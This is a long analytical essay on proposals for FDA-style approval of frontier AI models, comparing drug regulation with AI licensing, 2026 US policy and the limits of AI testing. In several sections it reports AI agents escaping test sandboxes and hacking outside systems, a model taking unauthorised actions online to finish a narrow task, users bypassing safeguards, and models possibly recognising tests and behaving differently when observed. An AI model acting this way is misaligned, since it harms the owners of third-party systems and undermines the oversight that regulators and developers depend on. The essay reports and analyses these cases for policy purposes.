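In 2017 Congress renewed the user fees for generic drugs, and the FDA made it easier for generics to enter the market. More generics entered, and prices fell. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2022) estimates that the benefits of this competition outweighed the harm to innovation, especially after 2016.

Generics can harm innovation by reducing the profit a firm expects from inventing a drug. Offsetting Behaviour's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a blog post on the study, explains why the number of generics matters in Mulligan's model, in which each firm decides how much to sell. Here is an example with made-up numbers. A drug costs nothing to produce and has 100 potential buyers, who value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100.

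| Firms selling the drug | Price | Original maker's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 2 | $33 | $1,111 | $2,222 |
| 3 | $25 | $625 | $2,813 |
| 4 | $20 | $400 | $3,200 |

The first generic costs the original maker $1,389, but buyers gain only $972. The second costs the original maker $486, and buyers gain $590. The first generic may therefore do more harm than good if it discourages enough research. Later ones are more likely to do good, so rules that allow only one competitor are a poor compromise.

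Mulligan's overall conclusion is plausible, but he can't fully separate the effects of the 2017 law from those of other changes. For example, Scott Gottlieb, a critic of slow approvals, took over the FDA that May. Mulligan's estimate of lost innovation comes from a model, because it is too early to count the drugs that firms decided not to develop.

Mulligan also found that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" because it helped the economy as well as people's health. He argues that most estimates of the harm from delay leave out what people do while they wait. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) describes this as rarely considered, and explains that people turn to substitutes that may be unsafe or useless and that often nobody is testing. But the vaccines had gone through large trials, so their success supports reviewing trial results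 quickly, not skipping trials.

### Approval as a certificate

Approval can also help unknown firms, because an approved drug has met the same legal standard whether it comes from Pfizer or a start-up. Carpenter and two colleagues argued in 2010 that approval can therefore increase demand and encourage new firms to enter the market. Moderna had never brought a product to market before December 2020, yet tens of millions of Americans took its vaccine within months. Government orders helped, but few people would have accepted an untested injection from a company they barely knew.

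Some start-ups fund a drug through approval without a larger partner. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found 13 such drugs from nine companies, with a median investment of $304 million per drug, including spending on failures but not the cost of capital. Many other small firms sell or license their drugs to larger ones. Patients may still get those drugs, but the large firms control them.

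Rogers found that more new firms entered after the FDA relaxed its rules in either way, which suggests that the cost of approval mattered more to them than certification. But doctors had used those devices for years and could judge a new version against the old ones. They can't do that with a new kind of drug from a firm they don't know, so certification probably matters much more for such drugs.

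## What has been proposed and tried as an FDA for AI?

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 law review article. He compared complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and thought dangerous algorithms could cause crises like the ones that shaped drug law. In a 2019 *Wired* article, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell called for an oversight body that would examine some programs closely and leave others alone, much as the FDA regulates medicines more strictly than food supplements.

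Politicians took up the idea in 2023. At a Senate hearing that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who also testified, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. According to Reason, speakers at the hearing also cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, which Altman called "a great analogy".

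In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which a new agency would license AI developers that tested their models before release, managed risks and data properly, and reported harmful incidents. The agency could also audit applicants. These conditions mostly concern how a company works, so the licence would have been more like permission to run a bank than approval of a single drug.

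Congress did not enact the framework. By July 2024, approval before release seemed "a distant prospect", according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, revived the proposal on a podcast on 6 October 2026. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) described his remarks as a call for an FDA-style approval system. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), Hinton said that drug firms have to spend around a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least as much. He guessed that only a year or two remained before things got much worse. According to Huxiu (2026), another Chinese site, he had recently attended a closed briefing for senators where the same idea was discussed.

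Hinton's figure of a billion dollars is about right if it includes the cost of failed drugs. He asked for proof of safety and did not mention proof that a model works, so his proposal is closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one.

### What would need approval, and when?

Three reports from 2023 and 2024 go into more detail. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote *Safe before sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The others are the AI Now report and *Certified Safe* (2024), which is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The three reports differ most on whether a regulator should approve the general-purpose model or the products built on it.

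| Report | What needs approval | When | Evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and Dunlop | High-risk foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products rest | Before sale, with checks during development and afterwards | The developer's proof that the model is safe | Regulators, helped by outside evaluators |
| AI Now Institute | Mainly applications, meaning products for a particular use | Before sale | Proof of benefit as well as safety, plus documentation of the underlying model | Left open |
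| *Certified Safe* | Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation | Before training and again before release | Tests agreed in advance for each safety requirement | A regulator, which verifies the firm's results |

*Certified Safe* contains the most complete design. A firm planning a very large training run would first apply for a "training authorization". It would describe the model, give a timetable, predict how the model's abilities would grow, and show that its safety and security measures were in place. While the regulator monitored the training, the two sides would agree on requirements for release and a test for each. After training, the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the firm would receive a document stating how it could release the model and what it had to do afterwards. The regulator could later order a recall.

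A suggested threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure President Biden used in a 2023 order on reporting. As of 2024, no model had reached it. Such a threshold is easy to apply before training, when nobody can yet test the model, and it keeps the regulator's workload small. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger. *Certified Safe* lists this among its main unsolved problems, along with deciding which requirements and tests would show that a model is ready for release.

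Drug law has no equivalent of requiring permission to train a model, since a chemist can make a new compound without asking the FDA. *Certified Safe* defends this requirement mainly as protection against theft. A model's "weights", the numbers that determine its behaviour, are effectively a single file, and a thief who copies it has the whole model. A stolen drug sample is much less useful, because the thief still has to work out how to make the drug.

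The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best for applications. A regulator can test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, but nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might do. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* also points out that developers of such models rarely make claims specific enough to test. For the underlying models, the institute suggests learning from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system. It would still require developers to document those models, including their training data, so that others could evaluate the products built on them.

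Efficacy is easier to judge for a product with one purpose, as the institute says, but reviewing only applications would miss the danger that has most worried the US government in 2026, a model's ability to hack computers. The model has that ability whatever product a company builds on it. Even reviewing the model before sale can be too late. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of models they had not yet released. Their complaint supports checks during development, which Stein and Dunlop and *Certified Safe* propose.

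The AI Now report also draws two warnings from the FDA's record. The agency's power drops sharply once a product goes on sale, and its dependence on fees gives companies leverage over it. The report does not recommend creating a new AI agency. Its main argument for FDA-style rules is that they would force AI companies to produce information, as the efficacy requirement forced drug companies to do.

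### The case against licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of technology regulation, argued against the idea in 2023 in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They called it a "recipe for technological stagnation" that could make America lose its lead in computing. They wrote about it again in 2026, after Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug".

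Their reply, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, makes four main arguments:

1. **Delay kills.** They cite beta-blockers, AIDS drugs, Covid tests and the "invisible graveyard".
2. **AI delays would cost more.** A late drug harms people with one disease, but a late general-purpose model could slow progress across the economy.
3. **Licensing protects big firms.** Large companies can afford lawyers and long waits, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't.
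4. **Licensing restricts speech.** AI models produce text and images, so a rule that requires permission before release may violate the First Amendment.

The first argument is sound in general, though the essay wrongly dates propranolol's approval for angina and high blood pressure to 1978. It also cites 10 to 15 years as the time needed to develop a drug, but most of that time passes before the FDA's review. An AI licence would cause a comparable delay only if it required years of trials.

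Review delays matter more for products that soon become obsolete. Thierer and Chilson write that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a 30-day review would take up 7–10% of a model's life. That percentage overstates the loss, because people can keep using the previous model during the review. They lose only the new model's improvements, which may matter little for drafting emails but a lot for designing a drug.

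The argument about big firms has some support from medical devices, where Rogers found that lighter rules brought in many new companies. A high computing threshold would exempt most start-ups from review, since the most capable models in 2024 cost over $100 million to train. Review would still burden a newcomer trying to compete with the largest developers. Altman supported licensing and Microsoft lobbied for it, which fits Stigler's theory that firms want regulation that keeps rivals out. But that doesn't prove that OpenAI or Microsoft wanted licensing for this reason.

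No proposal has settled how the First Amendment would limit an FDA for AI, which the AI Now Institute lists among the unresolved problems. A test of whether a model can hack into a power station is probably easier to defend in court than a rule about what the model may say.

Thierer and Chilson see some role for government. They support voluntary testing, common standards, quick responses to specific threats, and early access to powerful models for people who defend computer systems. But they mention the dangers of AI only in passing and say little about what happens if a dangerous model gets out. They are right that a regulator should count the benefits lost through delay, but it also has to count the harm from wrongful approval.

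### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

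Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually comes after that stage, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

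Section 3(c) prohibits using the order to create any mandatory licence or requirement for permission. The review is also much narrower than the FDA's, covering hacking but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The order has no provision for officials to weigh a model's benefits or to approve or refuse it.

### Nineteen days without two models

Anthropic soon released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. Within days there were reports that users could get round the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the company's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic decided it could comply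 only by shutting the models down for everyone.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. It allowed both models back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The Cato Institute reports that Fable returned with stricter safeguards and passed requests to weaker models more often.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a step towards wider release but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

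The government removed Anthropic's models from the market in hours, while the FDA needed more than two years to remove Makena after proposing its withdrawal. But the FDA had to publish its evidence and give the manufacturer a hearing. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said that officials had tested its model and assured the company that it was safe, and officials later justified the ban with verbal evidence. Without published test results, outsiders can't judge whether the shutdown prevented serious attacks or needlessly kept a useful product from people.

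### Is this a licensing system?

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He said there would never be an agency under Trump that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States already has a licensing system in practice. He returned to the argument in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions*. He writes that the system arose from a combination of steps, which together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The action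 against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

People with very different politics reached similar conclusions. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really made advance approval compulsory. An article in the AI newsletter Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

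Conner's description fits June and July 2026 well, when companies could not safely ignore the government's wishes even though no law required them to ask permission. It is less clear whether the system has lasted, because officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. A licensing system like the FDA's also needs required tests and a standard for passing them, and nobody outside the process knows whether these exist. The closest parallel is the drug law of 1938, which let a company sell a new drug unless the FDA objected by a deadline. But Congress gave the FDA its power to object and set the deadline, while the Commerce Department relied on export law.

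A few details of the framework have leaked. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, instead of one agency (Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*). Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. In October, Democrats in Congress were still pressing for answers (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The administration was still refusing to release details in early November, according to The Information.

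Keeping the tests themselves secret is partly justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But those risks don't justify hiding which models need review, who decides or how a company can appeal. The FDA, for example, publishes its rules while keeping trade secrets confidential.

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the informal system worse in some ways. An agency created by Congress has to give reasons, allow appeals and stay within its powers, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House. The FDA has not always met this standard, as the unexplained priority vouchers showed. But Sebelius blocked Plan B in writing, and a judge could overturn her decision.

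Unwritten rules also make it easier to punish a company for unrelated reasons. The administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the military's use of Anthropic's models. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. There is no proof that the dispute caused the action, but the government has published no evidence that would rule this out.

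The order also has defenders. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle but criticises the secrecy. Conner and the Cato Institute want Congress to write the rules, though Cato wants them to cover only significant risks.

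### Voluntary audits and European powers

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

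An auditor hired by a company is a weaker check than an FDA reviewer, who works for the government and can recommend refusing a drug. Before the accord, the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked Congress to require independent audits and let the government set binding standards. Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also override state AI laws, a step the groups behind the letter opposed.

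The European Union has gone further in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so these powers are closer to the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, but with larger fines.

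The EU's law may soon face its first test. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission can restrict a model once it is on the market but has no power over the tests in which these agents escaped.

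## Does AI meet the conditions that drug approval depends on?

All these plans assume that a regulator could find the models it must review and test them for the harms that concern it. The FDA can mostly do both for drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identified six conditions that make this possible and concluded that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might not yet meet them. They took no position on whether the FDA's system is good for patients.

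| Condition | Why it holds for drugs |
|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A drug is a particular molecule, which the law defines and the firm registers |
| Identifiable firms | Trials are expensive and patents need a named owner, so the FDA knows who is developing what |
| Tests that measure known risks | Doctors know the main ways drugs hurt people, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each one happens |
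| Testing the regulator can observe | Firms register human trials with the FDA, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part in them |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers pay only for listed drugs from licensed providers, so a secret drug has few buyers |
| An industry structure that supports the rest | Only a manageable number of firms work on any one disease, and doctors' professional standards control how patients use drugs |

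Each condition has exceptions even for drugs. People take supplements for their health without the FDA's approval, and firms leave many postmarketing studies unfinished.

### What exactly would the regulator approve?

The FDA can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. People who use the same AI model may in effect be using different products, because a customer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, or connect it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either change can alter the risks. For example, a model that can only describe a security flaw becomes more dangerous when it is connected to tools that let it exploit the flaw.

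A licensing law would therefore have to define how much change makes a new model. If every change needed approval, developers would have to wait for permission to fix a safety fault. If only new training runs needed approval, a firm could add dangerous abilities to an approved model without another review. The FDA has a version of this problem, since a firm needs separate approval to market a drug for a new use. But an AI model, unlike a drug, can gain new abilities when a customer connects it to other software.

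The definition would have mattered for Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos, because users could reportedly bypass its safeguards. A regulator that had approved the model and its safeguards together would have been relying on the safeguards, which were the weaker part.

Testing a model with its safeguards off and the best available tools attached would reduce the problem. The results would give a rough idea of the worst a customer could do with the model at the time of review, though better tools might appear a month later. Evaluators already remove safeguards when they test hacking ability.

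Withdrawing a model can be much easier or much harder than withdrawing a drug. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall them, and anyone who has them can try to remove the safeguards. Approving a model with public weights is therefore close to irreversible, so a regulator should want stronger evidence before doing it.

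### A small industry that can work in private

AI fits the conditions about firms much better. The developers of the leading models are easy to identify because few companies can afford to build them. In 2024 *Certified Safe* projected that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Training on that scale also needs large data centres, so Carpenter and Ezell think the companies supplying the computing power could detect a big training run even if the developer did not report it.

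This advantage could shrink. Better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, so smaller firms will eventually be able to build what only the largest can build now. Modifying an existing model is already far cheaper than training a new one.

Domestic approval rules would also leave a gap for models trained abroad. Carpenter and Ezell argue that common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs because the harm from a model can spread across borders. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States, but they gradually raised theirs without weakening American ones. Governments that see AI as a military asset, however, may be less willing to follow a foreign regulator's example.

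It is harder to oversee what a known firm does in private. A drug company earns nothing from a drug it keeps secret, but an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A regulator that reviewed models only before sale would never have examined it. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised use inside companies among its main enforcement challenges.

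AI also has no equivalent of the doctors and insurers who stand between a drug company and its customers. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it, as Medicare largely did with Aduhelm. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* calls this a second line of defence when the regulator has not been strict enough. Anyone with a credit card can use most AI models without a professional's approval.

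### Harm before release

In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell recognized that developing a model could itself be dangerous, mainly because someone might steal it. Events in 2026 revealed the more direct danger that a model may cause damage while it is being tested.

In July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected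 the models to the internet.

Better configuration would not have prevented every case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models themselves, which would do harm to complete a narrow task.

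Drug trials can also hurt people before approval, but those people have agreed to take part, unlike the owners of the hacked systems. A review just before release would have come too late to protect the owners. The FDA's 30-day check before a firm first tests a drug on people is a better precedent. An AI regulator could similarly check the containment for the most dangerous tests before they begin.

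### What can a test establish?

If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. They get this limit by dividing three by the number of patients. The method works because researchers know to look for liver failure, the patients resemble those who will later take the drug, and a liver reacts the same way whether or not it is being observed.

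AI tests can fail on all three counts. Carpenter and Ezell say that people can list some AI risks but can't assign them probabilities, and that nobody has thought of others yet. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and it covers only the scenarios they imagine. Financial regulators' stress tests had the same flaw before 2008, when they did not include a fall in house prices as bad as the one that followed.

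The paper's point about sample size is now partly out of date. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour by simulating its use in about 1.3 million conversations, far more than the number of patients in an ordinary drug trial. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the method's predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and it could detect behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. This is useful evidence about everyday faults, but if people sent a model a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day. Simulating ordinary conversations also reveals little about what a determined criminal could get a model to do.

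Hacking ability is easier to test than most dangers, because evaluators can see whether the model breaks in. But passing a test shows only the minimum a model can do. In June METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from this and other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The same month METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own. A regulator can refuse a licence to a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test, but it can't confidently clear a model unless the tests are hard enough for the model to fail.

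The evidence is weakest on whether a model might deliberately work against the people who control it. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden faults of this kind affecting their behaviour across many situations. It also said it might be wrong, because models might recognise tests more often than it believed and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

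Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from such faults was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out dangerous faults, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

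This is roughly like approving a drug because the dose is too small to hurt anyone. The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't show that a larger dose would be safe, and each new model is like a larger dose. A regulator could have used the evidence to allow the July models, but would have needed different evidence for models capable enough to do serious harm.

It can be hard to tell even whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

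Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach models to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested. By late 2026, the UK institute and Anthropic had both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed over whether training had improved the models or the models could tell they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

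### Who gets to see the evidence?

The FDA sees a firm's trial plan before the trial begins and the detailed data after it ends. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote their paper, AI developers were reluctant to share much about their models with anyone. Outside access has since improved quickly, at least at one company.

For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before both sides agreed on the final text. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's October review of the company's risk report, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

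On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. It kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

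An FDA reviewer also sees trade secrets that the public doesn't. The important difference is that the FDA can demand data and refuse to approve a drug, while METR depends on each company's consent and has no power to refuse approval. Four companies took part in its pilot study of AI agents used inside AI firms in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but any of them could decline the next one. Regulators also need far more people than a pilot study like this. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

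Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" safety. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes that companies' claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check their judgment. For now, a licensing agency would have to decide what counts as proof while also deciding whether a model had met the standard.

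Access to records is also not enough if there are too many to read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in from January, some seven months earlier. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that might show internet access. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

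*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an early draft of the paper, suggested that much of AI regulation might consist of laboratories and models monitoring one another. Something like this is probably unavoidable, because no human staff could read nine million transcripts. But a model may share the blind spots of the models it checks, particularly if the same company trained them all, so a regulator would also want to use a model from another developer.

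### A ten-month review

A drug's molecule stays the same during a review, and its competitors usually change little. AI changes much faster. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

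Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. If that continues, the best models' horizon grows during a review by a factor of

2^(months of review / 3.6)

The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives as the earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025.

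| Length of review | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the limit in the June 2026 order | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10 months, the FDA's standard goal | 6.9-fold | 2.7-fold |

Suppose a firm submits the best model available, with a horizon of 24 hours, or three working days. By the end of a 30-day review, the best models would have a horizon of about 29 hours. By the end of a ten-month review, it would be about 165 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The regulator would then be approving a model that few customers still wanted, and its maker might already be using a far more capable one internally.

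The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A change of that size would put growth over ten months between about 5.8-fold and 8.5-fold. The horizons, however, could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend, and the analysis could not rule this out.

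These figures measure capability, not risk. A model with seven times the horizon isn't seven times as dangerous, because danger also depends on who can use it, what it tends to do and how well others can defend themselves. One new ability, such as breaking into well-protected networks, could matter more than several doublings of the horizon. The horizon also mostly reflects performance on software tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)).

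The results for a submitted model would stay accurate during a long review, since the model doesn't change unless someone alters it. But the regulator's tests would meanwhile become too easy for the next models. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against reviews as long as the FDA's, but only a weak one against a 30-day check, provided the regulator has prepared its tests in advance.

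### Could a regulator create the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell do not think the poor fit rules out a similar approval system for AI, because law created some of the conditions that now make drug approval work. For example, "investigational new drug" is a legal category, and regulation led firms to set up departments that deal with the regulator and keep the records it needs.

The history of thalidomide supports them. When Merrell was sending the drug to doctors without the FDA's knowledge, anyone who checked the six conditions might have concluded that drugs were unsuitable for approval based on trials. Testing became visible to the FDA because Congress required it in 1962.

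An AI law could likewise create several of these conditions. It could define which models and modifications it covers, require developers to register large training runs and report incidents, and give government examiners a right of access. Developers would also have a strong reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug firms try to keep the FDA's trust because they will soon need approval for another drug, and AI companies would need their next approval even sooner.

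Creating valid tests would be harder. Congress can order a company to test whether its model has dangerous hidden tendencies, but it can't ensure that the test will detect them. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch and the difficulty of enforcing the rules perhaps the most important obstacles. Requiring tests would still help by giving companies a reason to pay for better methods. The FDA's standards developed alongside advances in statistics, pharmacology and cancer research, which the agency drew on.

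That took most of a century. Carpenter suggests in a draft that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would favour trying limited rules early and correcting them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning by trial and error may fail for the most severe AI risks. Congress could rewrite the drug law after Elixir Sulfanilamide, but it might be impossible to recover from a large enough AI disaster.

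## Which FDA failures could AI oversight repeat, and what would prevent them?

Each of the FDA's main failures has a cause that isn't specific to drugs. Most of those causes are already present in AI, some more strongly.

| Failure | Cause at the FDA | Is the cause present in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A drug stays off the market until the agency answers | Only where release needs permission |
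| Excessive caution | Officials take more blame for harm than for delay | Partly, but the pressure to release is stronger |
| Capture | The agency depends on firms for money, information and future jobs | Yes, more strongly |
| Unfinished follow-up | A firm gains little from further tests of a product it already sells | Yes |
| Political discretion | Leaders can decide on single products without giving reasons | Yes, as in June 2026 |
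| Barriers to entry | Approval costs a small firm about as much as a large one | Mainly for newcomers near the frontier |

Hardly anyone has tried the proposed remedies on AI, so the evidence for them comes mostly from drugs, medical devices and finance.

### Delay: what happens on day 31?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say what would happen if the body hadn't decided by day 30.

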